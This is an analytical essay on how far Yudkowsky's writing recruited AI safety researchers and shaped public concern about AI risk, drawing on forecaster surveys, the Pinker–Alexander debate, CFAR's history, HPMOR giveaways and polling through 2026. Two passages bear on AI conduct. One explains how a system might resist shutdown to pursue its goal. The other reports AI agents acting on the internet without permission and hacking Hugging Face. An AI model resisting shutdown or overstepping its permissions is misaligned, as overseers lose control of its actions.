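The estimates also seem to depend on the wording of the question. Smith gives the median from Grace's survey work as 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording, and the average as 15 to 20 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Alexander reports that more than half of the researchers chose at least 10 percent, which should put the median at 10 or higher, so he and Smith are probably describing different wordings or different years. None of these figures is directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent,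 because the survey also asked about permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

### What happens when ordinary people hear the case

Tournaments bring together people who enjoy long arguments about probability. Researchers can study how the wider public responds by randomly choosing what each person reads and then measuring their concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 10,800 participants. Some people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

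A few catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, without any training in reasoning. The headlines did not reduce concern about harms such as bias, which worried participants much more throughout. Showing people such headlines is direct advocacy, and its success doesn't show that they weighed the case well, since a misleading headline might have worked too. A test of Yudkowsky's premise would also have to measure how well participants reason and show them both strong and weak arguments. Good reasoners should respond more to the strong arguments than to the weak ones.

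Less Wrong's 2012 census gives rough evidence about people who had seen the case for AI risk at length. Respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. About 14 percent chose unfriendly AI, and 23 percent chose an engineered pandemic. So most of the regulars had not simply adopted the main fear of Yudkowsky, the site's founder. But a person can rank a pandemic first and still fear AI a great deal, so the answers don't measure how worried respondents were about AI.

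### Pinker against Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Alexander, two well-known advocates of reason, argued in public about AI. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist whose book *Rationality* (2021) teaches general readers about probability and common errors of thought. On 20 September, Alexander challenged him to a debate, complaining that Pinker had dismissed people with views like Alexander's as "paranoid and preposterous".

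In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any offence and wrote that he and Alexander were both rationalists who agreed on almost everything, but he stood by his view that most of the extinction scenarios were preposterous.

Pinker first argues that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising, from animals to dull humans to clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world by observing and experimenting, however clever it is.

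Pinker defends using IQ to compare people, but it doesn't change his mind. In a passage Hanania quotes in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Pinker compares IQ to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension and sound systems, but he argues that this doesn't explain how engines work, and that nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extending the scale.

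Alexander replied that his case does not depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if the same process keeps producing better models, one will eventually surpass people. He cited research that found a general factor of ability across animal species, and a study in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He accepts that current models are better at some things than others, but expects continued progress to raise even their weakest skills above the human level.

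Alexander also brought up a 2022 disagreement with Pinker about whether larger models would overcome simple failures, such as not being able to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected that they would, Pinker doubted it, and the next generation of models did so easily. Pinker has conceded some of this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly.

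Alexander has the stronger case on this part of the argument, much as the experts did on the tournament's AI questions. Thinking in terms of "intelligence" helped him predict what happened, while Pinker's objection to the word did not help Pinker predict it. But Pinker's point about experiments holds. A machine that reasons far better than any biologist may still have to wait for cells to grow, which would slow some routes to disaster.

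Pinker's second argument is that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire for power. Evolution gave humans both, but engineers could build a very intelligent tool without what he calls "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, reply that he has missed instrumental convergence. On this view, a machine could seek power without lusting for it, because money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. A system told to cure a disease might resist being shut down because it can't cure anything while it is off.

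That reply refutes the claim that the danger depends on a humanlike drive. But how strongly machines will seek power in practice depends on how well people train them, test them and discard the ones that misbehave. Neither man can determine that by reasoning about intelligence in general.

Pinker also objects to how people worried about AI reach their conclusions. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accuses parts of the rationalist community of starting with a couple of assumptions and then "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Yudkowsky warns his own readers against much the same thing in "Burdensome Details".

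Two people can differ modestly about each step towards a catastrophe and end up with very different estimates of the overall risk. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 17 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance, the overall chance is 1 percent. People who are worried usually reply that many routes lead to the same disaster, in which case these figures are too low.

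Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and he cites *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped to write, as an example of the genre. He mocks its timing by pointing out that 2027, the year given as most likely, was about six weeks away, although in the passage he quotes the machines kill humanity in 2030.

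Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary on the exchange (Robbins, 2026). He has a point, since nobody can derive one in five from a count of past cases. But a person who refuses to give a number still has to decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster, and that decision implies a rough probability. Stating the probability at least lets other people see and dispute it.

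Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander both consider AI dangerous and want regulation but not a ban. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He thinks talk of doom hinders that work. Alexander wants more safety research too, and an international agreement to slow AI development. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 25 percent could both support outside inspections of AI companies. They are more likely to disagree about slowing down, because a delay would also postpone the cures and wealth that AI might bring.

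## Why did the effort turn to selected people, and whom did it recruit?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which opened in 2012, taught reasoning in person, with exercises and feedback that essays can't provide. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, recalls that they at first hoped to raise the rationality of "millions, or at least of hundreds of thousands", through clubs and schools. According to an early post on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky's institute wanted to spin off an organisation that would write practice exercises for local meetups, high schools and colleges, and hold seminars and an annual conference.

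Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent. People often let these costs sway their decision about whether to continue. Someone who knew little about rationality was supposed to be able to teach a group to ignore such costs by reading the lesson aloud. Any plan to teach millions would need lessons that could spread without trained teachers, because an organisation that taught a workshop of 30 people every week would take more than 600 years to reach a million.

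The founders also imagined winning over the kind of donor who gives to art museums. They would argue that citizens who think better would be more likely to support laws the donor cared about. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2009.

By the time CFAR ran its first short camps in 2012, it had mostly given up on teaching the public. It now meant to teach people who were unusually easy to teach because they were willing and able to pay for a workshop and to practise. Salamon explains that she liked charging students because that made CFAR answerable to them, whereas a donor with a political agenda might pay it to make other people think differently. She also believed that she and her colleagues knew how to run good camps, and she had few good ideas for reaching anyone else.

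The last reason was probably decisive, since the lesson for meetups was the only method Salamon describes that could have grown quickly. The argument about payment is sound in principle, but she finds it ironic. CFAR was helping MIRI and receiving money from donors worried about AI risk, while some of its paying students were hobbyists who hadn't come for AI.

Some teaching for a wider audience continued. Julia Galef started her book *The Scout Mindset* while she worked at CFAR, and Salamon suspects that the book reached more people than the workshops. CFAR also helped with a class on rationality at the University of California, Berkeley. It favoured workshop applicants who seemed likely to teach others, and gave them more financial aid. Salamon guesses that Galef cared more about the general public than the other founders did, but she left after a few years. Someone who worked at CFAR from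 2017 to 2021 recalls that several colleagues still mainly wanted to raise the sanity waterline, and that the staff tried many times to agree on a purpose and largely failed.

### Teachers who hoped for a particular answer

Salamon now describes CFAR as focused from its founding on fairly small groups who might "strongly benefit the world", for example by working on AI safety. She says many of the staff sincerely wanted to make participants saner and planned their teaching around that goal. She also says she and some colleagues picked people who seemed likely to help the world and tried to influence them towards work that CFAR thought helpful. By her account, this drew participants into ways of finding meaning that made them "easier to influence and control". She would not have put it that way at the time, but she now thinks this influence conflicted with the teaching.

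A teacher who hopes that a student will choose AI safety has a reason to stop asking hard questions once the student leans that way. The course Yudkowsky imagined in 2009 guarded against this by forbidding the teacher even to hint at the conclusion. CFAR had no such rule, and its participants could hardly miss that many of the people around them worked on AI safety.

One critic made a harsher accusation about a camp for high-performing mathematics students. He recalled an old Twitter thread complaining that CFAR had promised these students general reasoning skills while really trying to move them into AI safety research. He couldn't find the thread again, and a second-hand memory proves little alone. But Salamon's own account partly supports the accusation, and she had no obvious motive to invent it. She still believes that the staff taught a good many people useful thinking skills, after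 years of work on how to teach them.

Critics also objected that CFAR's appeals for money kept the broad promise after the plan had narrowed. One appeal offered "aspiring young rationalists" the tools to make good decisions for the "economic, political and technological future of our society". Some readers on Less Wrong took this as a promise to improve reasoning among the general public, but one replied that it plainly described a small group whose later work would help everyone else. Salamon conceded part of the complaint. She said that when staff wrote appeals, they had asked what would sound good and be true, but not what they were prepared to commit to. Stating those commitments, she said, would have let the people CFAR didn't intend to serve know to stop counting on it.

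The appeals were therefore more vague than false. Even so, a donor who wanted ordinary people to reason better could have read them and paid for a workshop whose organisers were looking for AI researchers.

### Sixty-three thousand volumes of Harry Potter

Other people in the community looked for talent without teaching a class. Several admirers of HPMOR thought of giving copies to winners of mathematics and science olympiads, contests for school and university students that already identify exceptionally able young people.

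The largest of these projects began with a Russian crowdfunding campaign to print the book. It raised 11 million roubles, a record for the country, according to prog.world's *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, which appears to be a translation of the organisers' announcement. The organiser, Mikhail Samin, says he printed 21,000 sets of three hardback volumes. About 11,000 went to the campaign's backers, and in December 2022 he began sending others to winners of international and Russian olympiads who asked for one.

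He explained the purpose in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. The plan was for talented people to read the book, share it with friends and pick up some of the outlook and values of effective altruism. They would then receive emails about 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, and some would join the movement. His evidence was his impression that most Russian effective altruists had come to the movement through HPMOR and then the Sequences.

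Better reasoning is not one of the steps in that plan. Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, agreed with a commenter that most of the impact comes from "a fun attraction to adjacent ideas" rather than from what the book itself communicates. Whatever Yudkowsky intended when he started the story in 2010, the people giving it away openly used it to recruit.

Samin reported that by January 2025 he had contact details for 1,500 winners, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computing. He said he had also sent 2,126 copies to Russian libraries that had requested them, and had about 6,000 sets left that he did not know what to do with.

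There was little follow-up after the parcels arrived, because he had no time to contact the winners and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. He could report only an email telling some recipients still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented students, and "a couple of them became fellows". He thought a researcher would do more good by contacting the medallists one by one than by continuing most technical work on AI safety. He was an enthusiast, so this estimate may be too high, but it is odd to spend millions of roubles on finding gifted people and then make so little effort to contact them.

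He later emailed 1,700 winners to offer them a Russian edition of MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Within a few days he had shipped 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones, so roughly one winner in eight had accepted. These acceptances are better evidence of interest than the original gift, because they came later and the new book's subject is plain from its title, but they don't show that any winner changed careers.

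On 1 May 2026 he published reader data in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of the people who rated the book gave it 10 out of 10. He had an AI model write up the results and warned that some details other than the data might be wrong. He still had 5,500 sets, so he had given away only about 500 in sixteen months.

The ratings probably overstate how much recipients liked the book. He sent sets only to people who requested them, some of whom had already read it, and he collected opinions later with a voluntary form. If one in five recipients filled in the form and half of those gave perfect scores, only a tenth of all recipients would have given one. A high rating also doesn't show that a reader reasons better or has thought about AI since.

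### A base-rate problem in the Russian evidence

Samin has also claimed that nearly everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. Even if all of them had read it, that would only give the share of these workers who had read the book. Deciding whether to give the book away requires knowing the share of its readers who go into AI safety, which can be very different, as in the mammogram problem.

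He says elsewhere that he got 250,000 people to read HPMOR. Any plausible number of them now working on AI safety would be a tiny fraction of that total. For example, 50 would be one reader in 5,000. The book was so popular among mathematically inclined young Russians that, by his account, the country's largest broker used it in a New Year advertisement. Many future AI researchers would therefore have read it even if it had no effect on anyone's career.

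Even a small fraction could justify the cost. He paid about $5 to deliver each set, so sending 1,500 cost about $7,500 in postage. One extra capable researcher would be worth more than that, but it is hard to find out whether there was one.

Organisers could have tested this by offering books to half the winners, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves' careers some years later. But going into AI safety is a rare outcome, so even a well-run trial would probably have missed a doubling of the rate, which would be a very good result for a recruiter. If 1 percent of winners would go into AI safety without the book and 2 percent with it, the test would need about 2,300 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than all the winners he had reached.

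### The 2019 grant and the olympiad medallists who disagreed

An earlier plan to give HPMOR to olympiad contestants became one of the most disputed small grants in effective altruism. In 2019 an applicant received about $28,000 to buy four-volume sets, at up to $43 each, for some 450 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 200 at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. According to the application, the gifts would let the effective altruist and rationalist communities "establish initial contact" with gifted students.

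The grant had nothing to do with the crowdfunded edition. Samin says he was surprised to learn of it, and he denies the coordination with his team that was claimed in the grant. He notes that the 2020 mathematical olympiad didn't take place as planned, and thinks most of the money should have been returned.

Some people objected that a student at an olympiad may not want to carry home four hardbacks totaling 2,000 pages. One commenter suggested printing only the first volume and spending the rest of the money on an audio version that anyone could hear and a guide to what to read next. Others doubted that the plan would work at all, because they expected most recipients to leave the book unread, or to enjoy the story and ignore the message, which the book doesn't push very hard.

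Former medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed about such gifts. One doubted that medallists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving fan fiction to potential AI safety researchers. Another, who had gone into AI safety partly because of reading HPMOR ten years earlier, called the plan "extremely reasonable". A few personal stories can't settle the matter, because medallists whom the book drew into AI safety are more likely to join a discussion of the field than those who stopped reading and chose other careers.

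### What people in the field say influenced them

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much of the work on AI risk, ran the most detailed survey of how people came to that work. It covered "longtermist" careers, meaning careers chosen for their effect on the far future. Many respondents worked on AI risk, but others worked on the risk of engineered pandemics or on expanding effective altruism. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people in the autumn of 2020, offered each $200, and received 217 replies. The questionnaire typically took about three hours.

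The survey began with open questions about what in respondents' lives had most increased the good they expected to do. Respondents later rated how much each of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and places for discussion had helped or hindered. "Helped a lot", which they could choose for at most three items, counted for 10 points, "helped" for 3 and "slightly helped" for 1, with matching negative points for harm.

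Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts Yudkowsky's writing in the top group of influences, alongside 80,000 Hours, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. CFAR and Less Wrong were in a second group, which scored as high on some measures and lower on others. Respondents were supposed to credit the Sequences to Yudkowsky rather than Less Wrong, so the site's ranking reflects its other content.

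Open Philanthropy reports that no single influence received as much as 10 percent of the total points, though the highest-scoring received about 40 times as many as the lowest. When asked for the four things that had mattered most to them, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CFAR, which still ranked fourth among the people, organisations and works named. Most answers, such as a supportive family, medical school and an open mind, were too varied to group. Among the influences that could be grouped, organisations received about 40 percent of the credit, conversations with particular people about 30 percent, and writing about 15 percent.

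Ten of the 34 listed items came from the rationalist community or its fringes, and on average they drew more negative reactions than the others. Even people who owe their careers partly to this writing may object to the people around it. For example, the AI researcher Sonia Joseph told Bloomberg in 2023 that she first read HPMOR at 14. She later became a public critic of how men in the Bay Area's AI scene treated women.

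The survey's design favours the influences it was studying. Open Philanthropy asked advisers to recommend people with promising careers, and some advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about. Leaders of MIRI and CFAR helped shape the questions, and respondents knew that a major funder would see their names. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories" because they leave out most people who started towards this work but turned away.

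Success also meant doing work that Open Philanthropy valued, so a reader who studied the arguments carefully and concluded that AI risk was exaggerated would probably not have received an invitation. The answers also cannot distinguish the effect of Yudkowsky's lessons on reasoning from that of his arguments about AI, because the list combined them. High marks for his writing are good evidence that he reached future researchers, but they do little to show that he taught them to think.

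### Effective altruists as a wider sample

The effective altruism movement's surveys, which anyone can take, ask where people first heard of it. Nearly 2,600 people answered this question in 2018, and Less Wrong was among the three most common named answers, along with 80,000 Hours and personal contacts. Less Wrong had introduced a very large share of people until about 2015, but after that it brought in fewer each year even though the movement was growing. Slate Star Codex started to bring in more people around the same time and may have replaced some of Less Wrong's traffic.

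By 2020, personal contacts accounted for 16 percent of first introductions to effective altruism, 80,000 Hours for 13 percent, and books, articles and other blog posts together for 9 percent, according to the 1,912 answers in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA*. These were the three largest categories, so Less Wrong and Slate Star Codex each accounted for at most 9 percent. Both had fallen by between one and two percentage points since 2019. HPMOR had no category of its own, and people who came through it were mostly counted under Less Wrong.

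The professionals in Open Philanthropy's survey were somewhat more likely than this larger group to have come through Less Wrong or HPMOR, though personal contacts were the most common route for them too. About 4 percent had first met these ideas in a class at school or university, more than had first met them through Slate Star Codex.

The older surveys of effective altruists probably exaggerate Less Wrong's role. Organisers advertised one early survey on Less Wrong and Facebook, and acknowledged that this had brought in too many Less Wrong users. One reader advised treating it as a survey of effective altruists on Less Wrong.

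All these surveys also came before ChatGPT, and most of the influences in Open Philanthropy's data date from 2015 to 2018. For people who joined later, the evidence is mostly impressions. In an appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure reports that the researcher John Wentworth said he would not be surprised if most of those who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of Yudkowsky's essay *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a bleak assessment of humanity's chances against AI. Wentworth was guessing from occasional conversations. If the essay drew even half as many people as he guessed, its direct advocacy recruited more people in a year than a long course in probability could have.

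### "It influenced me" and what would have happened otherwise

A person who says that the Sequences led them into AI safety is describing how they got there, but the effect of the Sequences also depends on what that person would have done without reading them. Nobody can observe that, and people who try to imagine it tend to give too much weight to the book or friend they happen to remember.

Suppose 100 researchers each credit Less Wrong with their careers and have worked in the field for ten years, or 1,000 years in total. Suppose also that 70 of them would have found AI risk two years later anyway, through Bostrom's book or a university group, and that the other 30 would never have found it. Less Wrong then added two years of work for each of the 70 and ten for each of the 30, or 440 years in total. These numbers are invented, but the same 100 sincere testimonials would be consistent with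 an effect of 200 years or of 900.

Open Philanthropy has a little evidence that other routes existed. At least 13 of its 217 survey respondents said they had discovered two groups of these ideas separately, such as Less Wrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned only later that the two were connected. The survey didn't ask about this, so the real number is probably higher. Removing one source might have changed very little for these people.

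Self-reports can also understate the writing's importance. If a student learned about AI risk from a friend who had spent years on Less Wrong, the survey would record a personal contact. More than a third of first introductions in Open Philanthropy's data involved another person. Yudkowsky's essays may have influenced many of those conversations, as they influenced parts of Bostrom's work, but nobody has traced how many.

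Respondents weren't always consistent either. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 of them and found that about a fifth named one organisation or work among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one from the list. The form was very long and respondents were tired, and people reminded of an organisation can easily answer whether they like it instead of whether it helped them.

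Even a few recruits could have had a large influence, because the field of AI safety had only a handful of people when Yudkowsky began writing. Someone who arrived two years early could help shape what later arrivals worked on. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, judges that dozens of people working out of public view produced most of the practical progress on the worst AI risks. Writing about AI risk had influenced many of them years earlier. This fits the hope for a small band of researchers that Yudkowsky described in 2009 much better than it fits the goal of raising the sanity waterline.

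### Did the writing help to start the race?

The same reasoning applies to recruits Yudkowsky did not want. A persuasive essay about machines that could surpass humanity frightens some readers and makes others want to build one. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss artificial general intelligence, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

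Altman's claim about DeepMind has some independent support. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Yudkowsky had introduced two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco home in 2010. Thiel was already giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, and his firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. However, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind here through a personal introduction rather than through essays on probability. He could make the introduction because his institute had brought together the few people who took advanced AI seriously.

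As a founder of OpenAI, Altman knew what had moved him. But he was also, in effect, replying to his company's best-known critic, and it suited him to suggest that the critic shared the responsibility. His remark is another person's account of what influenced him, and it deserves the same skepticism as a grateful safety researcher's.

The founders had many other influences. Legg has credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with convincing him that such AI could come within decades, and in 2008 he completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and computer game designer, had wanted to build intelligent machines since his youth. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman recommended it early in 2015. Both also worried that Google, which had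 bought DeepMind, would control the technology alone.

Bostrom is only a partly independent source, since he had written for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky and drew on Yudkowsky's work in the book. But the methods behind modern AI came from neural network researchers who were not influenced by Less Wrong, and Google had its own large project in the field by 2011. Without Yudkowsky, some company would very probably have built powerful language models anyway. He may have changed which companies led and how early they started, but it is much less likely that he caused the race.

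Lightcone Infrastructure claims more broadly that ideas from Less Wrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. It made the claim in an appeal for about $3 million, as evidence that important people read the site. "Ideas from LessWrong" is a loose standard, which a leader could meet by using a term that began there. The claim is awkward in any case, because the site's founder wants to stop these companies' work.

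In the same appeal to donors, the organisation says that its wider social circle has probably done about as much harm as good, and that it isn't clear which is larger. This admission deserves more weight than the boast beside it because it could only cost the organisation money.

Some recruits to AI safety also went to work for the AI companies. Open Philanthropy's survey placed OpenAI in its second group, with CFAR and Less Wrong, largely because OpenAI employed some of the respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy valued most. Those respondents said that working there had increased the good they could do. Soon afterwards, a group of OpenAI's employees left to found Anthropic, which became one of its main rivals. A researcher who joined OpenAI to make AI safe might count as a success for Yudkowsky's teaching, or as help for the companies he opposes, depending on what the researcher did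 there and who would otherwise have had the job.

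## Did it change how the public sees AI risk?

By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI threatening human survival. Far more people now share Yudkowsky's concern than have ever read him, so his readers alone can't account for how widespread the worry is. He could still have influenced the public indirectly, if other people spread his arguments.

Polls on AI risk variously measure how concerned people are, how likely they think a disaster is, and how much the issue matters to them compared with others, which is called salience. The same person can be concerned about extinction, think it very unlikely, and base their vote on petrol prices.

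### Worry before ChatGPT

In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44 percent of Americans were already very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the figure was 55 percent. The polls were nearly eight years apart, so ChatGPT may have caused all of the rise or very little of it.

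In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults what would follow if machines could do almost all economically useful work better than people. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 22 percent expected the effects to be bad on balance.

Less Wrong can't have produced these answers, because only a tiny share of the public had visited it. Films such as *The Terminator* had shown machines turning on humanity since the 1980s, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Over two fifths of Americans already said they were worried, though few of them could have given Yudkowsky's reasons. He thought people needed a long education before the danger would make sense to them.

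### One question over three years

The best series comes from the polling company YouGov. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It put the same question to a smaller sample that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording. The latest figures, from September 2026, are in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares liberals and conservatives.

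| Date | Adults in sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| September 2026 | not stated | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The first survey took place three weeks after GPT-4 came out. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People worried about AI had never had so much publicity, but public concern was slightly lower by November and ten points lower by the end of 2024.

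Chance alone probably doesn't explain a fall of that size, since the 2024 survey's margin of error was about three points. A difference in method could explain some of it. But the figures don't fit the idea that people stay worried after hearing a warning. Many Americans may have had the news fresh in their minds when they answered in April 2023, and then thought about other things.

By September 2026 concern had risen again, among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. Three years later the figure had risen by 19 points to 61 percent for liberals and had hardly changed for conservatives. If a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed their minds, the national figure would have risen by about five points.

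In a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Party loyalty explains this split better than improved reasoning does. President Trump has opposed restrictions on AI, and some of the industry's leaders have become his allies. There is no reason why only liberals should have learned to reason better.

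The political pattern also depends on the question. In an early March 2026 poll of 1,004 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans were more worried than average, at 58 percent. In YouGov's survey on technology from around the same time, Democrats were the more worried party, but YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Forty-one percent of all respondents to that question were concerned. Losing control to machines may appeal to conservative fears about freedom in a way that extinction does not.

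### Concerned about something they think unlikely

On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. It estimated that 72 percent of the public worried little or not at all about AI. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so within fifty years. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4 percent picked AI, fewer than picked any of the other four specific threats listed.

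Public opinion can't have changed that much in eleven days, so the gap must come largely from the questions. YouGov asked how concerned people were about "the possibility" of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone else might answer "not at all concerned" because they think it won't happen.

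Survey answers about likelihood are also hard to take literally. In another survey, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 percent thought the same of nuclear weapons, 62 percent of an act of God, and 25 percent of an alien invasion. People who call an alien invasion "somewhat likely" to wipe out humanity probably don't mean what a forecaster would mean by it. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and it put AI well behind nuclear weapons.

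Two years later, the public still did not clearly see AI as the most likely cause of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025, a month before MIRI's book came out, and asked them to choose up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war led with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent and a pandemic with 26 percent.

### The polls of autumn 2026

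In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had accessed the internet without permission and done things nobody had approved. In the most serious case, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, publicly resigned. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to WVIA's guide to the factions in the debate, *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

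Public First polled people for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University ran its own survey later that month, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Shor, a Democratic pollster, posted findings on voters that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
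|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Shor | Voters | Likelihood that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely |

The similar headline totals of 63, 73 and 64 percent measure different things. The *Politico* total includes people who saw only a moderate risk, and without them it falls to 37 percent. Shor's question only required voters to think it somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably agree.

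The answer "almost certain" is also hard to take literally. If one American in six really believed that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, at least that many should have considered it the country's most urgent issue. But Shor said AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues among voters' priorities, about level with crime.

Even so, Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz welcomed the shift but suspected that the public's hostility to AI would look weaker after adjusting for how little weight people gave the issue. He thought salience was rising fast from a low level.

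The midterm elections of 3 November suggest that AI remained a fairly low priority for voters. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for AI and every other issue combined.

AI also affected the elections through data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that run it. More than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, according to the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities didn't want one in their community. Earlier CBS polling traced this opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. TPM's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centers and fear of extinction as two separate kinds of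 hostility to AI. That seems right, so the exit poll is weak evidence that Yudkowsky's argument moved any votes.

### What people fear from AI

Yudkowsky particularly fears a machine that pursues its own goals against human wishes. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The poll was conducted in late September, after weeks of news about agents that had escaped their limits, so the timing was very favourable to his view.

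Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and most want to slow AI development without stopping it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent wanted American companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Chapman University included questions about AI in its annual survey of American fears for the first time. Among 1,221 adults, 51.9 percent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third among all fears, and 49.7 percent feared harm to the economy, which ranked seventh. Because the questions were new, the rankings don't show that these fears had grown. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), a Greek news article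 in Stoxos, reports the result as AI's first entry into the top ten.

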